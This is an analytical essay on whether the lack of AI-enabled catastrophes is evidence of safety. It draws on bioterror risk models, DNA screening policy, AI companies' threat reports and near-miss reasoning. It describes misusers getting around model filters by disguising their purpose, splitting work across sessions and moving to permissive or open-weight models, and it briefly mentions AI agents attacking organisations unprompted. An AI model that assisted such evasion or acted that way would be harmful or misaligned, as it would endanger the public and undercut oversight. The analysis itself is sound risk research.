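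No publicly known attack has used a pathogen built from ordered DNA in the 24 years since the poliovirus experiment. By the rule of three, that excludes rates above about one attack every eight years, a much tighter limit than the AI record provides. Screening was voluntary and patchy for most of that time, so the absence of attacks did not depend on compulsory rules. But until recently the work also required rare skills, and the same limit need not hold if AI makes those skills less important. The record also would not include an attack with a pathogen obtained some other way.

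Experts disagree about the danger, and this history does not settle the disagreement. Epstein and colleagues describe three camps. One regards screening requirements as largely for show, since the laboratories that use synthetic DNA already have safety oversight. Another fears that a lone attacker with AI assistance could start a pandemic. A third sees screening mainly as protection for the industry. The first two camps would both have expected the past 24 years to look much as they did.

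In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory nucleic acid synthesis screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise the letter (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Their support suggests that the companies don't regard their own filters as sufficient, though they also have a commercial reason to want another industry to carry part of the burden.

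The November 2026 policy requires federally funded researchers to buy only from certified suppliers, which must check customers and screen every order of 50 or more units of DNA or RNA. According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a government laboratory will test the screening tools, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Experts gave the policy qualified praise. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the testing laboratory would get the money it needs. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-author of the 2024 test, welcomed the policy but criticised vague wording that could leave loopholes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that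 machines already in laboratories are exempt.

The rule makes screening compulsory for federally funded buyers but not for anyone else. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Comparing the two groups would be nearly useless for judging whether screening explains an absence of attacks, because the covered group consists of grant-holding scientists and an attacker is more likely to be in the other one. Many suppliers also serve both groups and may screen everyone. If no attack happened in the years after October 2027, the policy would deserve credit only to the extent that it had changed how suppliers treat customers it doesn't cover.

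One provision could produce better evidence than the absence of attacks. Certified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Most flagged orders will come from legitimate scientists. By tracing the rest, investigators would produce the first systematic count of people who try to place such orders without a good reason.

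## How few people attempt mass-casualty attacks

The number of people who attempt mass-casualty attacks may be very small. Refusals, account bans and DNA screening can only stop people who try, and the public record contains hardly anyone who has tried to kill thousands of people with a disease. The reason no AI-enabled catastrophe has occurred since May 2025 may be that almost nobody has the wish, skill and patience to carry one out.

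This explanation fits the biological and chemical thresholds much better than the cyber ones, because criminals attack computer systems all the time. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that cybersecurity has a "huge sample size" of successful and failed attacks, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

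### From wish to attack

The harm rate for deliberate attacks is a product of three numbers:

successful attacks per year = people with the wish × share of them who attempt it each year × share of attempts that succeed

As an invented example, suppose that 500 people in the world seriously want to carry out a mass-casualty attack, that 1% of them make an attempt in any year, and that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. There would be five attempts a year and, on average, one success every 200 years. If an AI model made each attempt five times as likely to succeed, there would be one success every 40 years.

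The formula for quiet periods gives a probability of about 99% for 18 months without a successful attack before the uplift, and 96% after it. Knowing about the failures would help little. Someone who knew that all seven or eight attempts in those 18 months had failed could rule out only a chance of success above about one in three per attempt, which is far above the 0.1% before the uplift and the 0.5% after it.

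The number of attempts also limits how much damage a better model can do. If people make one attempt every 50 years, even a model that made every attempt succeed could not cause more than one attack every 50 years, unless it also led more people to try. It might, since an easier task attracts people who would not have bothered with a harder one. If the model also tripled the number of attempts, there would be one success about every 17 years.

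### The record of attacks

The Aum Shinrikyo cult wanted to kill many people and had the money and patience to try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The cult tried several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, gave up, and made the nerve agent sarin instead. In 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. According to Transformer, they could have killed hundreds if they had released it as first planned.

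The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher, so he already had the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

Righetti collects several counts of other cases:

| What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks with biological agents, 1970–2019 | 9 |
| Cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, twentieth century | 14, of which 8 obtained one |
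| Attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain a biological weapon, in one database | 130, of which 26 succeeded |
| Attempts by individuals among those 130 | 48, of which 10 succeeded |

The totals differ because the compilers used different definitions, but all show that attempts are rare and that most do little damage. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. The totals leave out plots that the police never made public or that the plotters abandoned. For example, the United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant poison, this century, but some specialists told Righetti that they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it, which is over 30 times the public rate.

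Trained biologists vastly outnumber known attackers. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to equip a laboratory. If that number had been constant since 2001, one suspected attacker would be a rate of about one per four million such people per year. One case is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but it suggests that people with these skills seldom use them to kill.

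### Righetti's estimate of the risk

Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site trial, wrote his report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He estimates how likely lone attackers are to engineer a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He defines lone attackers as one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. The table gives his central estimates. Where he thinks a large improvement in AI would change an estimate, the new figure is in brackets.

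| Group, worldwide | Number of people | Serious attempts per million people per year | Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | Share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 | 20% (40%) | About 65% |
| Science or engineering degree | 20 million | 0.03 (0.06) | 1% (11%) | About 30% |
| Others with enough money | 200 million | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.1% (1%) | About 30% |

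A serious attempt means at least a month of work. If each rate holds for everyone in its group, two or three people a year would begin one, and about one in 300 of them would be able to finish. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus would start an epidemic at 20%. He therefore estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, with an uncertainty range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

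The improvement in brackets is his own threshold. A model would reach it if a trial showed that it enabled ten more science graduates per hundred to make an influenza virus within three months, and if expert judges found the attack plans it helped write satisfactory. The yearly risk without further safeguards would then be about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to nearly 13%. The Active Site trial found no such gain from mid-2025 models.

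Part of this increase comes from Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to attempt an attack if they knew that a model could help them. Without that assumption, his central figures imply that the risk rises four- to fivefold, not sevenfold.

He estimates that of those who put in one month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. He based these figures on case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, then checked them against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. The people surveyed put a science graduate's chance of making a virus at 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Most successes would therefore come from the few who lasted a year. To raise the risk much, a model would have to help people succeed within the first few months, before most of them stop.

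Those forecasts may overestimate the difficulty. About 7% of the Active Site novices without AI finished the core tasks in eight weeks, although they worked with a harmless virus in a well-equipped laboratory. If dangerous viruses were nearly as easy to work with, lack of intent would explain more of the past rarity of such attacks than those forecasts imply.

Six experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with the more capable AI. They had read Righetti's estimates first, so their agreement is only partly independent.

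The rate of attempts is the least reliable number in the model. An appendix to the same report estimates that about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, or one attempt every 50 years among 20 million science graduates. The rate in the table is 30 times higher, or three attempts every five years. An error in the main text may explain some of the gap. One of Righetti's comparisons is with plots to kill American presidents, of which there have been 32 since the Second World War. The appendix correctly converts this to about one plot per 400 million adults per year, but the main text treats it as 32 per 400 million.

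How much AI could matter depends on which rate is right. At the lower rate, a model that made every graduate's attempt succeed would lead to one attack every 50 years and, with the 20% chance of spread, one epidemic every 250 years. At the higher rate, the same model would lead to an epidemic about every eight years.

### Whether intent or skill is the obstacle

People who think intent is the main obstacle point to trained biologists as evidence. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Batalis told Transformer. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, said in the same article that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy".

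Even terrorists have reasons to avoid using disease as a weapon. Many want attention or political change, which they can get more easily with a bomb or an assassination. A contagious virus may also kill the people an attacker claims to fight for. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as chemicals and anthrax. Covid-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

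If this view is right, a threshold based on how much a model helps novices measures the wrong thing. A model could meet it and make little difference, because very few novices want to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the cost and expertise needed to make biological weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century. But this trend also suggests that lack of skill was not holding back many attackers. If it had been, the record should contain more attacks.

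Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds to this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), writing that a powerful AI for rent "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He worries that there may be many such people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. Until now, the people who wanted to do this have mostly lacked the skill. Training more biologists did not change that, because a doctorate takes years of steady work and probably puts off most disturbed or impulsive people. AI could give the skill directly to people who already want to use it.

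Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that the unskilled might have "stood to benefit the most" from AI. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible and expects a serious risk to build up over a few years, so eighteen months without an attack do not contradict his view.

The record of the biologists shows how few skilled people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Amodei's argument depends on how many of the people who want to would succeed if they had the skill, and that number can be large even if very few skilled people want to. But his argument also requires a fair number of people who want to, and the evidence for that is thin. Righetti tried to estimate how many there are from people's beliefs. He reckons that about 450,000 Americans might endorse ideas that could justify causing an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or the hope of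 an apocalypse. After allowing for how rarely extremists act on their beliefs, he expects an American to make a serious attempt about once every ten years, with a range from more than one attempt a year to fewer than one a century.

Righetti and Amodei also disagree about who is likely to attempt a biological attack. Righetti assumes that a trained biologist is ten times as likely to try as another science graduate, because the biologist knows that such an attack is possible and has a better chance of success. If he is right, having the skill makes people more likely to want to attack. Attempts were rare while biological attacks were hard, and that difficulty may be why people settled for guns. A model that made biological attacks easier would then increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

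In his model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' success in the laboratory rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. So although low intent explains the past record well, it is a poor reason to assume that uplift would be harmless, because nobody knows how low intent would stay once the task became easy.

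### Trained insiders and states

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices. In Righetti's baseline, people with doctorates in laboratory biology make up less than 0.1% of the people he considers but account for about 70% of the risk of an attack. With the improved AI, his central figures imply that their share of the risk falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for most of the rest.

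A novice threshold can therefore matter a great deal for future risk but provide little information about present risk. The most plausible attacker during the quiet period was someone already working in a laboratory. Such a person might use AI to save time or avoid a mistake, so a developer could miss their requests among similar ones from colleagues doing ordinary research. Checks on laboratory staff and materials are probably a better defence against these attackers than AI refusals designed to stop beginners.

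Righetti's model leaves out states, which can hire the experts and buy the equipment they need. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on its biological weapons programme, the United States about $700 million and South Africa about $30 million. In the 1970s, Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists, far more than terrorists have killed with biological agents since 1970.

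States hold back from using such weapons mainly because the weapons are hard to control and endanger the states' own soldiers and citizens. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, suggests that AI might one day help advanced programmes limit a weapon's effects to particular groups or places. It calls this speculative but argues that it would dramatically alter states' incentives. AI would then make states more willing to use weapons they could already make. The novice thresholds do not cover this possibility, and the absence of attacks by novices is not evidence for or against it.

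### Rare attacks and real danger

If few people attempt such attacks, harm will be rare, but a single success could still cause enormous harm. Righetti assumes an epidemic of this kind would kill about 2.5 million people on average. He estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers at present and about 14,000 with the improved AI. He considers the present risk much smaller than other public health priorities, but thinks the higher figure would justify targeted safeguards.

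The number of attackers can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half were by people inspired by a group they had no connection with. Publicity for one biological attack, or for a newly discovered virus, might prompt several people to attempt attacks at about the same time. In the three-factor model, tripling the number of attempts has the same effect as a threefold uplift, but no test of an AI model would detect the increase in attempts.

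### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The most useful evidence would be a count of serious attempts with a record of where each one failed. If the obstacle is intent, very few people should make an attempt, even among those who have a capable model without safeguards, whereas if it is skill, people should regularly try and get stuck on technical problems. The existing figures are slight evidence that the obstacle is skill, since 38 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon did not obtain one. But these figures do not separate people who lacked knowledge from those who lacked money, lost interest or were arrested.

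A rise in attempts after models improved would also support Amodei's argument, especially if the new plotters had no scientific training. To show such a rise, researchers would need a reliable count of attempts in earlier years, and would have to account for police and companies now looking harder for plots.

Investigators could also study the diaries, messages and search histories of people who planned mass killings with guns or explosives, which may show whether they considered using a disease and why they dropped the idea. A model that made such attacks easier would be dangerous if many of them gave up the idea because it was too difficult, but it would change little for people like them if almost none had thought of it.

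Laboratory trials cannot show how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack, because their participants have no wish to harm anyone. Righetti expects the rate of attempts to be harder to estimate than the other numbers in his model, and thinks governments with access to secret information have a better chance of estimating it.

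## What reports of disrupted misuse show

AI companies publish the closest thing to a public record of attempted misuse, because they can see much of what their users ask for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly report on people they have caught using their models for crime, espionage, propaganda or weapons work. These reports are good evidence that people try to misuse the models and that the companies stop some of them, but poor evidence of how many people try, because the companies choose which cases to publish and miss many others.

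### How a company makes a threat report

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team that writes the company's reports learns of suspicious activity from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then review what the user did and identify the user if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the company's filters and policies, and share some findings with governments, other companies or the public.

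A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows these steps in practice. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised its location and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

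Identifying who is responsible is often the least certain step. Anthropic could not link one Chinese user, who was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system, to a specific organisation. Google has an advantage here because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after they have been hacked. Investigators can learn from a victim's systems what the attacker achieved, in addition to the requests recorded in a model's logs.

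The company then decides what to publish. Anthropic's September report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and copying Claude's abilities into other companies' models. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

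### Harm that has already happened

The hacking cases are the strongest evidence in these reports, because they have victims. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if they had.

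Anthropic also found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic had reported similar cases a year earlier. Its August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported an espionage campaign, probably run by a state, in which Claude Code carried out many stages of the attacks by itself. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. By September 2026 Anthropic was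 finding the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

In cybersecurity, then, the absence of catastrophe can't be because no one is trying or because the danger is hypothetical. The attackers in these cases did not even use Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. But their attacks were of ordinary kinds, which OpenAI's High level concerns, and none came near the damage that the Critical level describes.

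Reports of disrupted misuse also don't show how much of the harm AI caused. Anthropic defines uplift as the harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators could not observe what the same criminals would have done without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that gangs were stealing and selling data long before they had language models, so some of these thefts would probably have happened anyway.

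Google's reports describe the same trend towards attacks that need fewer people. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google wrote that its own discovery "may have prevented" this. In September Google described a campaign that could steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in six hours, though Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) notes that people remained involved and many techniques were still experimental. The Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next report on 16 November. *Google威脅情報報告*, a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, says that Google had found the first AI system able to turn a published security fix into a working attack without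 human involvement.

OpenAI's most recent cases concern propaganda, which the capability thresholds do not cover. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had banned accounts from Russia and Iran. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the second-highest level of a scale that researchers use for such campaigns, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described another elaborate campaign, which seemed to reach only small audiences. The different results suggest that access to a model did not decide the outcome.

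### Five biological cases and the question of intent

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques involved.

| Research | How the user reached Claude | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform serving dozens of scientists | Blocked the grant request; the platform later sent such requests to a competitor's model |
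| Adapting bird flu to mammals | One researcher, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Did not block the request, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms, for painkillers and other medicines | One researcher in a state-supported programme | Allowed most of the work |
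| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | One researcher, who told Claude to keep descriptions vague | Allowed most of the work |

In the third case, the customer used Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as having CB-1 capabilities, to draft the whole application in about an hour. The filters allowed the work in the last two cases because Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to restrict new research by specialists.

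Anthropic does not claim that any of the five intended harm. The same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and a careful weapons scientist would present every request as medical research. Scientists may not know that they are working on weapons. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic therefore regards open talk of causing harm as a sign that a user is unsophisticated.

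The users' secrecy is also inconclusive. Most of them hid their location or identity, but any scientist in a country Anthropic does not serve would have to do the same to use Claude. A vaccine researcher there is therefore nearly as likely to do this as a weapons researcher, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The instruction to keep descriptions vague in progress reports is harder to explain innocently, though official secrecy rules might account for it. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

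These cases show that skilled scientists want AI help with research that could make pathogens or toxins more dangerous, and that some will go to considerable trouble to get it. They don't show that anyone wanted to carry out an attack. Anthropic likewise writes that the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases are also nearly irrelevant to the thresholds that mention novices, because all five users were working scientists, but they are more informative about state programmes.

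### The alleged ricin plot in India

The alleged intent is much clearer in a case from India. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men in November 2025, and India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) filed charges in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, the agency accuses the men of planning to poison people in public places with ricin, under the direction of handlers linked to Islamic State. It also alleges that the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory.

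The accused deny this. In The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe*, the doctor's lawyer said that a stranger lured his client into what the client thought was a castor-oil business, that nobody told him to extract ricin, and that police found no ricin on him. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has tested the charges and that the agency did not state in its summary how far any preparations had got.

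The evidence that AI played a part is second-hand. WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a summary of press reports circulated by an American security organisation for water utilities, states that the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them, and that he was following detailed instructions from his handler. The investigating agency's statement, as the Hindustan Times quotes it, does not mention AI. It isn't publicly known what he asked ChatGPT, whether it refused, or whether he learned anything he could not have found with a search engine. Since he had a handler's instructions, ChatGPT may have contributed nothing.

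If the allegations are true, the case adds to the small number of known plots and is evidence that some people do attempt such attacks. It does not show whether the thresholds were set correctly, because the accused was a doctor, not a complete novice, and police stopped the plot with an arrest at a toll plaza. The Tribune's *India's ricin plot bust exposes ISIS push towards bioterrorism* reports that the United Nations team monitoring al-Qaeda and Islamic State found that both have a "sustained interest" in chemical and biological weapons but have struggled with the technical side. This gives some support to the view that lack of skill is an obstacle, at least for organised groups.

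In a second Indian case, a car bomb killed at least 11 people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) misdates the attack to 2024. Investigators allege that one of the accused had used ChatGPT to research how to build explosive rockets. Even if the allegation is true, it does not establish that the model contributed to the deaths, because the attack used a car bomb. Both cases became public through Indian investigators rather than a developer's threat report.

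### What a ban proves

Almost every published case ends with a ban, but this doesn't show how often companies catch misuse. A company can write a case study only about someone it has caught, so its reports would look much the same whether it caught nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

Bans also come after the user has received some help. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Filters blocked many of its requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

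A ban also doesn't stop a person from acting. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter, and the family of a wounded girl is suing the company for not alerting the police. In the chikungunya case, the filter blocked the grant request as intended, but the research continued and Claude later helped to edit its results.

A ban averted a catastrophe only if the person wanted to cause one, could have succeeded with the model's help, and had no other way to succeed. No published case establishes all three. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the five users in the biological cases had a 10% chance of meaning harm, a 5% chance of succeeding if they did, and a 50% chance of being stopped permanently by losing access. The five bans would then have had a little over a 1% chance of averting an attack. That would make them well worth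 the effort, but even without them the chance of no attack would have been about 97.5%. The reports can therefore justify safeguards without showing that safeguards explain the absence of harm.

### Missing totals and motives to publish

The largest published set of cases covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues, who analysed the cases for the company, matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the users sought help writing malicious software. Only 6.5% used the model to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into, and these users had the highest average risk scores.

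Guru and colleagues report that the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They infer that attackers are becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Even with no change in the true mix of attackers, the share would have risen this much if Anthropic had become about 2.6 times better at catching the riskier users relative to the others. The report doesn't include the figures needed to check this.

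The sample also probably overrepresents serious cases. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify them. People who do more with a model leave more detail. The risk score adds points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so it isn't a measure of harm, and a user who never attacked anyone can still score highly. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

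Other reports leave out even basic numbers. CNA notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in October. Some of the evidence also comes from the attackers' own boasts. The Russian operators had asked OpenAI's models to help find incidents they could claim credit for, and OpenAI could not confirm everything in the operators' internal reports.

The publishers also have commercial motives. Research firm Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* says of these reports, "It is marketing", because they are meant to show customers that the company detected an abuse, stopped it and prevented a repeat. Forrester still recommends taking them seriously, since only the companies that run the models can see this activity. The motive affects which cases appear, though it does not make them false. A company has more reason to describe a dramatic attack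 that it stopped than one that it missed, and dramatic cases also suggest that its models are powerful. Anthropic's biological cases support its conclusion that companies should offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users, which is how it already sells some of its models.

### Misuse that developers cannot see

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on what defenders know about attackers' use of AI, calls AI companies' usage logs the clearest source available. But the logs don't cover open-weight models that people run themselves, and an attacker can split a job between several companies' models so that each company sees only a harmless-looking part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several models.

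Attackers are already doing this. When Claude would refuse a request, the chikungunya platform sent it to a more permissive model. According to *גוגל*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, Google's September report describes a Chinese espionage group that broke into organisations' cloud accounts and ran open-weight models there, at the victims' expense and where no developer could monitor them. Copied models may add to the problem. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and its research suggests that such training can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

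The essay predicts that misuse will become harder to detect. It argues that attackers will leave monitored services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too strict to work around, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Better safeguards could therefore reduce the number of detected attempts either by discouraging attackers or by driving them away from monitored services, and the published figures would not show which had happened.

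### Figures that would make the reports usable

To make these reports useful as evidence about the four explanations, the companies would have to report the same quantities at regular intervals, using the same definitions each time. They could do this without naming anyone or publishing dangerous details.

| Figure | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| All serious attempts found, by type of harm, including the dull ones | Whether people are trying |
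| How much activity the company searched, and with what tools | Whether a rise comes from more attempts or from more searching |
| Share of planted test accounts that investigators caught | How many attempts the count misses |
| The point at which each attempt stopped, and the apparent cause | Whether refusals, lack of skill or loss of interest ended it |
| Number of banned users who returned or moved to another company | Whether bans prevent misuse or displace it |

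The third figure matters most, because it converts a count of detected attempts into an estimate of all attempts:

estimated attempts = attempts found ÷ share of test accounts caught

Suppose a company reports five serious attempts to make a biological weapon, all of which failed. If its investigators catch half of the test accounts, there were probably about ten attempts. If they catch one in 20, there were probably about a hundred. The company could not directly know whether the attempts it missed also failed. If they did, the chance of success could be as high as 26% with ten attempts but only about 3% with a hundred, both at 95% confidence. The same five cases could thus support very different conclusions about how dangerous the model is.

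A company that does not want to plant test accounts could compare two independent ways of finding misuse. Suppose its filters identified 60 users, outside tips identified 40, and 20 users were on both lists. The filters caught half of the users identified by tips, which suggests that they catch about half of all cases. There would then be about 120 cases in total, of which the company had found 80. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low if clumsy users are easy to find by either route, which seems likely, and it leaves out anyone who never used the company's models. To cover those people, investigators would have to record which AI tools they find on suspects' devices after an arrest or an attack, as Indian investigators seem to have done.

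## Near misses and small harms as signs of hidden danger

Threat reports describe people who deliberately misuse a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government disclosed another kind of event, in which AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The known damage was small, so none of these events ended a quiet period as defined in the first section. They may still be signs of a latent danger, meaning a risk whose causes are in place but which has not yet produced the harm. When people discover such a danger before the harm occurs, it is usually through an inspection or a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

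### Two readings of one event

Suppose a mudslide heads towards a house, but a clump of trees happens to divert it. The owner may conclude that the house is safe from mudslides, or that the next one will probably hit it. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first reading a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable near miss. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* stresses that the two terms describe how people see an event more than the event itself, and that most people see near misses as false alarms.

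The right reading depends on what stopped the mudslide. If a wall the owner built held, the event is evidence that the wall works, at least against a slide of that size. If the trees were there by chance, the next slide may miss them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on luck. The broader definition suits AI incidents better, because luck and barriers often both play a part.

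A barrier that holds is only partly good news, since something else must have failed for it to be needed. If a disaster requires two independent barriers to fail, then

chance of disaster per run = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails

Suppose that a company relies on two barriers and believes each fails one time in ten, so it expects a disaster about once in 100 runs. In its first 20 runs, the first barrier fails ten times and the second holds each time, which makes ten near misses and no disasters. The lack of a disaster is consistent with the company's belief. But the first barrier seems to fail about half the time, so even if the company is right about the second, it should expect a disaster about once in 20 runs, five times its original estimate. Ten successes are too few to show that the second barrier is better than the company thought, since at 95% confidence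 it could still fail up to 26% of the time.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. According to Physics Today, two NASA engineers urged a redesign in 1977, after laboratory tests showed a gap in the seals under pressure, but NASA rejected their judgement. By 1985 the O-rings were regularly causing problems, and on one launch at 53°F (12°C) they eroded severely.

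The shuttle came back safely each time, and NASA officials treated this as evidence that the O-ring seals were good enough. On one flight, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected NASA officials' use of the term "safety factor". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he explains that engineers may build a bridge to bear three times its expected load to allow for unknown loads and hidden flaws. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks at all. The O-rings weren't designed to erode either, so the erosion showed that something was wrong with the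 joint. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could predict how deep it would go next time. Feynman compared the officials to someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot.

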